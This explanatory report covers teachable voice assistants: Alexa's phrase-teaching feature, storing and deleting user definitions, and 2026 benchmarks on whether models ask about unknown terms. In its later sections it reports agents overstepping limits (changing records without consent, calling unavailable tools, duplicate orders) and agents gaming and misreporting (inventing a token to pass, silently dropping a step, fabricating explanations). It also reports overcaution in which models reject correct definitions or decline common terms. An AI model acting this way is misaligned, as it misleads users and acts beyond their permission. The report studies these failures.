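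In December 2021, Amazon extended teaching to cars, starting with heating and cooling, wipers and interior lights. According to Gore, drivers could explain what "full blast" meant for the air conditioning. He also gives the commands for removing definitions, "Alexa, delete the last thing I taught you" and "Alexa, delete everything I have taught you". Amazon also added preference teaching, which it describes in *How Amazon is using self-service to democratize AI* as a way for customers to tell Alexa which skills to use.

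It is unclear whether Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, still has interactive teaching. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* says that Alexa will ask clarifying questions when it doesn't understand a request. In the example, a user wants help planning a summer trip, and Alexa asks how many days the trip will last. That is an ordinary clarification question, and the page has no example of Alexa asking what a phrase means.

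In Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, the user says "It's dark in this room" and Alexa adjusts the lights, with no mention of a teaching session. In 2020, Amazon used almost the same sentence as an example of something a customer could teach Alexa. Inferring the action is quicker and will usually be right for a dark room, but it is less reliable for a private phrase such as "study mode".

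Amazon's privacy information doesn't make clear whether the older teaching feature still works. The March 2026 UK edition of Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says the company keeps some data to "remember the things you've taught Alexa", but "taught" could cover many kinds of information. The May 2026 US edition refers instead to preferences and to things customers have "shared with Alexa", such as notes. Devices that can't run Alexa+ stay on the original Alexa, so teaching may still work there.

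Alexa+ has several other ways to keep what a user tells it:

- **Notes.** Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* explains that users can ask Alexa to remember any number of facts, such as a friend's birthday. To change one, the user asks about it and then gives the new information.
- **Corrections.** If Alexa plays the wrong song called "Hello", the user can correct it once, and it will remember whether they meant Adele's or Lionel Richie's.
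- **Routines.** Users can create smart-home routines by voice, according to Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+*. Amazon also gives the example, in its Canadian guide to Alexa, of a routine that starts the coffee machine when a particular person says "Good morning".
- **Preferences.** In July 2026, BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* reported that Alexa+ can recall preferences weeks later, and that users can view and delete what it has learned in a privacy dashboard.

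Someone could use these to define study mode, for example by saying "Remember that study mode means 50% brightness", but Amazon doesn't explain whether Alexa uses such notes when it controls a lamp. A routine is more certain to change the light, but it links a trigger to fixed actions, so a routine for the living room might not help with "set the office light to study mode". The user also has to think of creating the note or routine in advance. The 2020 feature began when a request failed, which is when a user is most likely to discover that a definition is missing.

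### Who can use and delete a definition

Storing definitions by account, as Amazon promised in 2020, doesn't keep them private within a household. Anyone using a device on the account can hear the notes in Remember This. Sharing is convenient for a phrase like "study mode", but less suitable for a private one like "my therapist's office". Two people sharing an account may also give the same phrase different meanings. Alexa can distinguish people who have created a voice ID, and an assistant could use this to check the speaker's own definitions before the household's.

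Deletion is more complicated than the commands from 2021 suggest. In the US edition of its FAQ, Amazon warns that Alexa doesn't support spoken deletion requests in every case and may not always carry them out correctly. Deletion can take some time, during which Alexa may still use the data. Deleting voice recordings and transcripts doesn't delete notes or remembered preferences. If Amazon has already trained a system on the data, it may keep that system. Spoken commands for erasing recordings no longer work in Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*.

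The most useful command for a teachable assistant would be "forget what study mode means", which removes one definition and leaves the rest. An on-screen list of taught phrases would also help, since people can't delete a phrase they have forgotten teaching. When the assistant deletes a definition, it must also erase any copies it made for other rooms, so that it asks about the phrase the next time it hears it.

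### Wrong, outdated and conflicting definitions

A stored definition can be wrong from the start because the recogniser misheard the answer or the model extracted the wrong words. With an extraction F1 of around 96, roughly one definition in 25 would have some error. The quickest safeguard is for the assistant to repeat the definition in its reply, as in "OK, study mode is 50% brightness," which takes a second or two and doesn't require an answer. The assistant can also treat a new definition as provisional until the user has used it again without objecting.

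When the user objects, the correction has to take priority over the earlier answer. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes a question-answering program called TeachMe that stores corrections as sentences. In one example, it wrongly answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user explains that pennies are made of copper and that magnets don't attract copper. When someone later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieves the sentence about copper from its memory and answers correctly, without any change to the underlying language model.

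With simulated users, TeachMe needed corrections on only a quarter of the training examples to score within 1% of what it scored with corrections on all of them. After real users taught it on a small set of questions, its performance on a hidden test improved by more than 15%.

TeachMe's memory would suit private definitions less well. It retrieves up to five sentences by matching their words with those in the question, then gives them to the model, which may or may not use them. If the memory contains both "study mode is 50% brightness" and "study mode is 70% brightness", the search is likely to retrieve both, because they match the request equally well, and the model has to guess which is current. A lexicon with one current value per phrase and person avoids this, because the new definition replaces the old one. The assistant can keep the old value in case the user says "change it back".

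Some definitions are correct at first but become outdated. "The end of the semester" refers to a new date every few months, "my baseball practice" may move when the season changes, and "my workplace" changes when the user gets a new job. Other definitions stay correct. Alice's birthday will always be March 9, although the assistant has to add the right year each time. The slot type is only a rough guide to whether a definition will last, since "Alice's birthday" and "the end of the semester" are both dates. The assistant could ask whether an event repeats, or let the definition of a single event expire when its date has passed.

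Answers that use relative dates become outdated fastest. If the user says that Alice's birthday is "tomorrow", the assistant should store the calendar date, because the word "tomorrow" will refer to a different day if the assistant reads it the next day.

A definition may also refer to another one. Suppose the user explains that study mode is "the same as reading mode", which is 40% brightness. If the user then changes reading mode to 60%, study mode will stay at 40% if the assistant copied the value, but will also change to 60% if it stored a link. The user's words suggest a link. If the assistant stores one, it should mention study mode when it confirms the change to reading mode. If the user asks it to forget reading mode, it should first copy the value into study mode.

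The hardest conflicts are between a definition and what the user does later. Suppose someone asks for study mode, the lamp goes to 50%, and they say "a bit brighter". They may have changed their mind about study mode, or it may just be a dark afternoon. If the assistant replaces the definition at once, one cloudy day could make it wrong for other days, but ignoring the remark might force the user to repeat it every evening. The first time, the assistant can reasonably brighten the lamp and leave the definition unchanged. If the user makes a similar correction on another day, it can ask, "Should study mode be 60% from now on?"

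## Testing the whole exchange

Teaching an assistant "study mode" helps the user only if every step works, from finding the phrase to setting the right brightness next time. A detection score measures only the first step, so a correctly marked phrase counts as a success even if the user ignores the question.

A component that scores well by itself can also make the whole system worse. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built 16 booking and information systems from different components and tested each with a simulated user. A neural network that writes the system's replies scored 51.6 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human wording, while a simpler component that retrieves stored sentences scored 33.1. But when the researchers replaced the retrieval component in their best system with the neural network, the share of completed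 tasks fell from 80.9% to 43.0%. They suspect that the network's replies more often omitted details or added wrong ones, which BLEU hardly penalises.

### The 2017 simulation

Jia and colleagues did test a whole exchange, though without live users. Live tests are slow and expensive, and their crowd workers might have answered even nonsensical questions. Instead, the researchers replayed recorded conversations:

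1. The system reads a recorded request and asks about each phrase it marks as unknown.
2. A program compares that phrase with the phrases in the reference questions. Two phrases match if they overlap and differ only in punctuation and stopwords, which are common words such as "on" and "my". The researchers added a few words, such as "restaurant", that carry no information in this setting.
3. If the phrases match, the system receives the answer a person gave to the reference question. If they don't, it receives no answer.
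4. The system pastes any answers into the request, interprets it again, and gets a score for the final booking details.

The assistant therefore gets an answer if it asks about "on my brother's next birthday", but not if it asks about "brother's" alone. The table shows the results for personalised requests. The last column shows the gain in F1 per question, compared with asking nothing.

| System | Precision | Recall | Slot F1 | Questions per conversation | F1 points gained per question |
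|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 96.1 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 0 | n/a |
| Naive detector | 95.1 | 49.5 | 65.1 | 1.03 | 8.7 |
| Full procedure | 95.3 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 1.20 | 12.7 |
| Perfect questions | 93.9 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 1.08 | 26.2 |

The full procedure here uses the vocabulary and syntax signals, which had a phrase-level F1 of only 36.9, but it still achieves 54% of the gain from perfect questions (15.2 of 28.3 points). Better detection alone can't eliminate the errors, because the system misses 23.3% of the booking details even with perfect questions.

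Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is too strict in one respect, because a real user may give a helpful answer to a question that drops or adds an important word. It is too lenient in others. A bad question gets no answer, so it can never produce a wrong definition, which probably helps keep precision near 95 in every row. The matching rule can also be too loose, because it ignores the stopwords listed in NLTK, a language-processing library. These include "before" and "after", so a question about "lunch" could receive the answer recorded for "after lunch".

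### Why the simpler detector won after retraining

When Jia and colleagues added their 178 personalised development requests to the tagger's training data, the naive detector's slot F1 rose from 65.1 to 78.3, while the full procedure's slot F1 barely changed, from 71.3 to 71.1. The tagger had clearly improved, but the hand-written rules kept the full procedure from benefiting.

The researchers don't analyse the cause, but the rules can make a correct result wrong. Suppose the retrained tagger marks exactly "my mom's birthday" in "a table for my mom's birthday dinner". The syntax rule then climbs from "birthday" to "dinner", so the assistant asks about "my mom's birthday dinner". In the simulation, that question gets no answer. The scores fit this explanation, since the two systems have almost the same precision (94.4 and 94.9) but the naive detector has much higher recall (66.9 against 56.8).

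The rules compensated for a tagger that had not been trained on any private phrases. Once the training data resemble what users say, the tagger is often right, but the rules still override it. A team should therefore test its detector with and without each rule whenever it retrains the tagger, and remove any rule that no longer helps.

The reversal may be smaller in a real product because many of the 178 requests share phrases with the test requests, while a new user's phrases will be new to the tagger. Jia and colleagues suggest a compromise, which they did not build. The system would estimate how much a request differs from its training data, then use the tagger for familiar requests and the rules for the rest.

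### Most requests need no question

The full procedure asked 1.20 questions per personalised conversation and 0.38 per ordinary one. The second rate is lower, but ordinary conversations are probably much more common. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations contain a private phrase.

- The 950 ordinary conversations produce 950 × 0.38 = 361 questions.
- The 50 personalised conversations produce 50 × 1.20 = 60 questions.

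The assistant asks about 421 questions, 361 of them (86%) in conversations where the user had nothing to explain. Even if the other 60 are all useful, the total is −181 under the values used earlier for deciding when to ask (+3 for a useful question and −1 for a needless one).

This problem is hard to see in the public test data because they contain almost as many personalised requests (416) as ordinary ones (440). In that mixture, only 25% of the questions would occur in ordinary conversations.

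Jia and colleagues point out that the naive detector also asks 0.30 questions per ordinary conversation because of blind spots in the program that converts slot values for the booking software. The detection rules account for only the other 0.08. The table shows what would happen at different shares of personalised conversations if the developers fixed only the conversion program.

| Personalised conversations per 1,000 | Needless questions now | Share of all questions | Needless questions after the fix | Share of all questions |
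|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 376 | 97% | 79 | 87% |
| 50 | 361 | 86% | 76 | 56% |
| 200 | 304 | 56% | 64 | 21% |

At 50 per 1,000, the fix turns the loss of 181 into a gain of 104 without changing the detector. A needless question annoys the user equally whichever program caused it, so a test should count all of them. To keep needless questions below half of all questions at that share, the system could ask at most one in every 16 ordinary conversations.

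### Comparing detectors across papers

Three papers report phrase-level F1 on the personalised restaurant requests.

| Detector | Private phrases in training | Phrase F1 | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, confidence and syntax | no | 40.3 | 416 |
| Shen and colleagues, calibrated entropy and syntax | no | 48.5 | 594 |
| Ping and colleagues, slot and chunk heads | no | 55.3 | 416 |
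| Ping and colleagues, slot and chunk heads | yes | 76.6 | 416 |

The ranking is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Shen and colleagues tested on all 594 personalised requests, including the 178 that the others left out, and their scores also include correctly labelled phrases. Ping and colleagues scored "slots with unknown concepts" but don't say whether their parser had to identify a phrase as unknown or only label it correctly. Their system also starts from BERT, so part of its lead over the older recurrent networks comes from the encoder.

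Shen and colleagues may also have evaluated the older methods under the 2017 set-up and the new method under a different one. For three combinations of signals, the precision, recall and F1 they report for the older methods are all within a tenth of a point of the 2017 figures. Such close agreement would be surprising if those results came from a test with 178 more requests and more generous scoring.

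All four scores also exclude ordinary requests, so a detector could rank first in the table and still ask far too many questions in use. Neither later paper tests its detector in the 2017 simulation, and it is unclear how far a phrase F1 of 55.3 would raise the slot F1 of 71.3. The data are public, so a team could run every detector on the same 416 personalised and 440 ordinary requests and compare slot F1 and the number of questions asked.

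### Simulated users are too helpful

A recorded conversation can't respond to a new question, so developers increasingly have a program play the user. These simulations can be misleading. When Takanobu and colleagues had 100 crowd workers try five of their systems, the best system succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 80.9% in simulation, and another succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 40.4%. The system that ranked last in simulation, at 27.8%, ranked second with people, at 27%. The two measures differ slightly because the workers judged success for themselves. Even so, a team choosing between these systems by simulation could have discarded the second best.

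Language models are more fluent simulators, but they still don't behave much like people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models tended to volunteer complete information early, express little real uncertainty, and change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. This behavior made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

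A simulated user of this kind would probably define study mode as "50% brightness" on the first try, which tests little. The developers should instruct it to give difficult answers, such as "make it brighter" or a question about the weather, as often as real users do.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A difference of a few points between two teaching systems therefore means little unless it holds with several simulators, and testing for some groups requires real users.

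### Satisfaction can rise while checking falls

Asking people whether they liked the exchange isn't enough either. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people received advice on everyday decisions from an assistant that either asked two clarification questions first or asked none. Some of the advice broke a requirement in the user's instructions. People who answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the advice (an average of 55.0 seconds versus 80.7) and accepted more of the faulty advice unchanged (52% versus 39%). They were most likely to accept a fault when it was in a part of the decision they had just been asked about.

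These were not teaching questions, and a wrong brightness is easier to notice than a missed delivery deadline. But the result makes a lack of objections less reliable as a measure of whether the assistant has learned a phrase correctly, because the user may have stopped checking.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and user satisfaction separately for nine language models that carried out website tasks for simulated users. Among 800 failed tasks that required an action, the users initially believed that 56% had succeeded. After they saw what had changed on the site, that fell to 27%. A test of a teachable assistant should likewise both check the lamp's actual setting and ask the user.

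An assistant that asks more questions does not necessarily help more. Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked were about a requirement the user had left out. When Li and colleagues forced one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, average completion on the users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

### No live experiment on teaching a voice assistant

No published experiment appears to have tested the complete exchange on a voice assistant with live users and their private phrases. Ping and colleagues score each part of Amazon's system separately. Amazon released the feature to customers, but Amazon Science gives no figures for how many sessions succeeded or how often people reused what they had taught.

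*Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes the nearest live test, in which 70 crowd workers built structures from coloured blocks by typing commands into a program called Voxelurn. If Voxelurn can't interpret a command, or the user rejects all its interpretations, it asks the user to define the command in terms it can already interpret. One user defined "add palm tree" as a trunk with leaves on top. The workers built 230 structures in three days, and 85.9% of the last 10,000 commands used language they had taught the program.

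This is good evidence that people will teach a system and reuse the results, but weaker evidence for a lamp. Everyone shared the definitions, so a worker could benefit without teaching anything, and the program asked about whole commands, so it never had to find an unknown phrase. There was also no comparison group without teaching. Wang and colleagues learned that users must not be able to redefine the basic commands, because when they could, a word such as "red" acquired several meanings and the confusion spread. This supports protecting phrases like "stop" and "never mind".

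*Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* counts reuse in a similar way. This 2018 study of robot commands found that participants who shared definitions used an average of 51 taught commands and 54 built-in ones. Two of them, who apparently had little programming experience, defined very little and gave step-by-step instructions instead. A high average can therefore hide people who teach the system very little.

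A live test on a voice assistant is feasible. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) reports one on a leading commercial assistant, with 300 ordinary conversations and 150 in which the assistant also offered interesting facts. Average satisfaction was 40% higher in the conversations with facts, which were also 37% longer. The researchers considered the extra length mostly a good sign, but in a teaching session it could mean that the assistant had to ask again.

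### A test plan

The plan below starts with labelled requests and ends with live users.

| Measure | Calculation | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each blocking case | Share of requests that get the right response, and share that get a teaching question | Labelled requests for each of the seven cases, from overheard speech to requests with no gap |
| Teachable requests lost | Share of teachable requests that the checks or the relevance threshold stop | Labelled requests with private phrases |
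| Needless questions per 1,000 requests | Questions that reviewers judge needless, divided by all requests, times 1,000 | A random sample of real requests |
| Task completion | Share of requests with an unknown phrase that end with the device in the state the user wanted | Device logs and a short follow-up question |
| Abandonment | Share of teaching sessions that the user leaves before giving a usable definition | Session logs |
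| Reuse | Share of taught phrases the user says again within 30 days, and how often the stored value is then right | Request and device logs |

Each blocking case needs its own score because a high average could hide complete failure on cancelled requests. Each case also needs enough examples. If the assistant makes no mistakes on 100 cancelled requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 requests, it could be as high as about 1%.

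Abandonment is harder to measure in speech than on a screen. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that people searching the web can skip a clarification question and go straight to the results, which may not be possible when the system only speaks. The test should therefore count silence, "never mind" and a change of subject as ways of leaving. It should also measure patience by how many questions people answer, which is a better guide than how many they say they would answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, but half said afterwards that they were willing to answer 6 to 10. They were taking part in a shopping study, and someone who wants a lamp dimmed will probably have much less patience.

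To test whether the assistant reuses a definition correctly, the team should check the second request as carefully as the first. The tests should vary the wording ("my study mode") and the room, and include a request made after the user has deleted the definition, when the assistant should ask again. The average number of reuses can replace the four uses of "study mode" assumed in the earlier calculation of when a question is worthwhile.

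The live test should assign users at random to two groups. When the assistant finds an unknown phrase, one group gets a teaching question and the other gets an ordinary clarification question, such as "What brightness would you like?" Either question can lead to the right lamp setting the first time, so any advantage of teaching should appear when the user says the phrase again. The comparison must include people who decline to teach, since those who finish a session are likely to be more patient.

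Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in task completion from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 350 requests with unknown phrases in each group. If 5% of requests contain an unknown phrase, the team needs about 7,000 requests per group. In practice it needs more, because requests from the same person tend to succeed or fail together.

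## How often language-model assistants notice what they do not understand

A language model gets no lookup error when it meets an unfamiliar phrase like "study mode", so unless a developer adds a check, it asks about the phrase only if it notices that it doesn't understand it. Researchers published three large tests of this ability in 2026. The first uses terms that don't exist. The second withholds a detail or a tool from an agent, which is a language model that acts by calling other programs. The third pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with nearly identical ones that it should not. None directly tests private phrases, and none includes models from the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 series.

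### Questions about invented terms

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a collection of 62,411 terms and names that look real but refer to nothing. To make a term, their program replaced half the words of a real one. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", blending "enteric" and "macromolecule" to form the new word. To make a name, it joined a common pattern to an unrelated phrase, which produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The program then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded the 28% of candidates that already occurred there.

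Of the test questions, "Is 'X' a real term?" leaves open whether X exists, while "What does 'X' mean?" and questions about when or where X originated presuppose that it does. A model that answers any of these as if X were real must have made the answer up, so the test needs no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the tested model abstained in each reply, for example by expressing doubt or asking for context. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

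The table gives the share of replies that treated the term as real, for a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
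| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 85.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, accepted 67 of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 441 when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least 374 terms that it did not accept as real.

Requests to an assistant usually presuppose that their words mean something. "Set the living room light to study mode" and "What does study mode mean?" both presuppose that a study mode exists. As a remedy, a developer could have the model answer a separate question before it acts, such as whether this user has ever explained "study mode", though Jung and Gonen did not test this.

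Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Each new version of Gemini Flash in the table explained more of the invented terms than the one before. Qwen 3 32B explained 13.7% of them, compared with 8.0% for Qwen 3 14B, and Llama 3 70B explained 50.9%, compared with 26.4% for Llama 3 8B. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, whose rate fell from 54.8% at the low reasoning setting to 41.0% at the medium setting. But the medium figure covers only the answers it finished, and it ran out of space before answering about a fifth of these questions.

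A model can also have a low rate because it tends to decline to answer in general. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B were among the best models tested on the full collection, but they also declined to answer relatively often when asked about common, real concepts. An assistant with this tendency would ask users to explain familiar terms such as "fifty percent".

### Abstaining is not the same as asking

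Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five kinds. The model may express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant something else, ask for context, break the phrase into parts and guess, or decline to give a detail while assuming the thing exists. Only a request for context is likely to lead to a definition. The paper charts the mix of kinds for each model but doesn't give the percentages. Its main score gives all five kinds equal credit, so a model could do very well without ever asking the user anything.

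The researchers inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 also contained false or made-up claims. When asked where the fictional "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, then described a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

In other replies, the model answers about a different term without telling the user. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for example, a model may explain the death-inducing signaling complex, a real term that looks similar. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution and warn that users are likely to overlook it. They could not count the harmful cases systematically, but they measured a mostly harmless version, in which the model corrects the spelling of a term, such as "constantflow element", to a form that people use. Counting all of those replies as abstentions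 would lower the average error rate by only 0.45 points.

In the lamp example, an assistant would make a silent substitution if it treated "study mode" as the manufacturer's "reading mode". The lamp would come on at a reasonable but slightly wrong brightness, and the user might never learn why. The assistant can reveal the substitution by naming the setting it used, as in "OK, reading mode, 40%".

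Web search reduces the problem for invented terms. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before they answer, and often abstain when the search finds nothing. They don't give a rate for this. They also expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few results and with languages other than English. Some organisations can't allow searches for privacy or safety reasons.

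Search could make matters worse when a phrase is private. No page gives this user's definition of "study mode", so a search would probably return advice on desk lighting and instructions for other lamps, which would make the model confident in the wrong number.

### How far invented terms resemble private phrases

Using invented terms is reasonable because models treat them much like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, which occur at most 15 times in the text collection, but at only 0.31 with those for common concepts. The result should apply to some extent to private phrases, because the meaning the user intends is also absent from the training text.

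Models were also slightly more likely to explain an invented term if it read naturally or resembled a real term, though the correlations were only about 0.2. "Study mode" reads more naturally than almost any other term in the collection, so models may be slightly less likely to notice that they don't understand it.

The main difference is that a model is right to deny that "entermolecule chemistry" exists but would be wrong to deny that "study mode" does, since only the second term refers to something. The model would also meet "study mode" in a command, with a room and a device as context, whereas the benchmark's terms appear in short questions about the terms themselves. The 41.6% shows that Gemini 3.6 Flash often explains a phrase without any basis when the wording assumes there is something to explain. Because of these differences, it is not an estimate of how often the model would guess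 at a private phrase.

Models can also reject correct definitions when asked to judge them. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly wrong version of each, for example by removing "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". Most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the wrong versions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for made-up reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient and often accepted a definition after pointing out a problem with it.

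If a user answers a teaching question by defining "study mode" as "50% brightness", and the assistant then uses a language model to check that definition, the model may reject it, even though the user decides what the phrase means.

### Missing details and missing tools

A language model that controls devices can also go wrong by acting when it should have asked. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for detecting this. The method classifies each of an agent's turns as calling a tool, asking a question, refusing, or confirming, then compares that class with the one the situation requires.

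They applied it to 26 models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks over several turns. It has four categories of 200 conversations each. In two, the agent has everything it needs and should call tools. In a third, the user leaves out a required detail, so the agent should ask for it. In the last, the benchmark withholds a tool until the next turn, so the agent should say it can't do what the user wants.

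The benchmark's own score misses many of these errors because it looks at the state of the simulated system. In one of the paper's examples, the user leaves out a required detail and the agent makes up an access token, "my_token", to call a tool with. The benchmark still gives the agent a pass. The same thing could happen with a lamp:

1. The user asks for study mode, which the agent knows nothing about. It should ask, but it sets the lamp to 70%.
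2. The benchmark doesn't grade this turn, because the correct response would not have changed anything.
3. The simulated user follows a script and supplies the missing detail anyway, by mentioning that study mode is 50%.
4. The agent sets the lamp to 50%. The final state is correct, so the agent passes.

A real user has no script to follow, so unless they notice that 70% is wrong and object, the conversation ends after the first step and the failure goes unnoticed.

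Zhao and colleagues detect when agents pass without asking by comparing an agent's pass rate with the share of conversations in which it asked. If the agent had to ask in order to pass, its pass rate could not be higher than that share. xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically to call tools, passed 74.5% of the conversations with a missing detail but asked in only 8.5%. It therefore passed at least 66% of them, or 132 of 200, without asking. It also had the highest overall accuracy of the 26 models, so a team choosing an agent by that score would have picked one that rarely asks for missing details.

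| Model | Asked for the missing detail | Passed | Refused when the tool was missing | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 45.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 63.0% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |

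Most of the general-purpose models asked for a missing detail much more often than they admitted that a tool was missing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking is a normal part of conversation, while refusing goes against training that rewards tool calls. GPT-5.4 was an exception, refusing more often than GPT-5 but asking less than half as often, so an upgrade can make an assistant worse at asking.

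When a user said "fill up my car" without giving an amount, Qwen3-8B asked how many litres to add. In another conversation, the user asked the model to add fuel and then start the engine, but it had no fuelling tool. It started the engine and didn't mention the fuel. A tagger makes the same kind of error when it drops "study mode" and switches on the lamp.

Some agents call tools that aren't available. In a simulated stock purchase, xLAM-2-8b sent a complete order through a missing tool. When the benchmark restored the tool on the next turn, the agent sent the order again, leaving the user with a duplicate.

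Asking does not guarantee success. GPT-5 asked in nearly every conversation with a missing detail but reached the right result in only 41.0% of them. Most of those failures were probably unrelated to the question, because GPT-5 passed only 53.0% of the ordinary conversations.

The diagnostic sets a low bar, since a single question anywhere in a conversation counts as asking. Its results also depend on the setting. On τ²-bench, a simulation of airline and shop customer service, xLAM-2-8b asked at least one question in all 36 tasks in which customers withheld information until asked. On the leaderboard, it asked in only 19.5% of the conversations with a missing detail. The customer-service tasks may make questions harder to avoid, because an agent can hardly start to change an order without asking which one.

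τ²-bench also requires agents to get the customer's explicit consent before they change a record, but its scoring doesn't check whether they do. Zhao and colleagues checked this separately. GPT-5.4 obtained consent before every change it made. Qwen3-14B did so for 28.8% of its changes in the airline tasks, and 36.4% of its changes occurred in tasks that it passed.

To catch bad calls before they take effect, the researchers built a detector that flags a call if its tool is unavailable or if it contains a value the model was never given. The system withdrew the first flagged call and told the model not to use a tool on that turn. This raised GPT-5.4's refusal rate for missing tools from 65.5% to 89.0%. But across six models and the two kinds of gap, pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. Many interventions occurred on turns where the model was right to call a tool. For the five models with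 downloadable weights, only 11% to 49% of interventions occurred on the turn that needed a question or a refusal.

Replacing the bad call with a fixed refusal only on the correct turn raised the pass rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. That version found the turn using the benchmark's answer key, which a real assistant doesn't have. A developer who flags every brightness value the user didn't state should therefore also test the flag on requests like "make it a bit brighter", which require a number the user didn't give.

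### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. One task is complete, and the agent should carry it out. The other differs in one respect, such as a missing detail or tool, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. This prevents an agent from doing well by asking about everything, as it could on a test that contained only incomplete requests.

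An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability p handles both tasks in a pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The benchmark, from July 2026, contains 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. A program checks whether the agent carried out the action in question, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent refuses or asks in its final reply. For tasks that only call for information, the score depends only on the reply. The 17 models handled 45.7% of pairs correctly on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

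Three of the eight categories bear most directly on teachable assistants. The last row averages the published scores of all 17 models.

| Model | All categories | Missing parameter | Ambiguous action | Insufficient tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 69.4% | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
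| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 41.3% | 40.0% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 51.6% | 43.3% | 55.6% |
| Average of 17 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 67.1% |

"Study mode" is most like the ambiguous actions, the lowest-scoring of the three categories, because in both cases the agent can see a plausible action to take. Agents in this category completed the clear tasks 37 percentage points more often than they held back on the unclear ones, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the low scores. However, each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a score of 33.3% has a standard error of up to about 9 points, and GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 on ambiguous actions could be chance.

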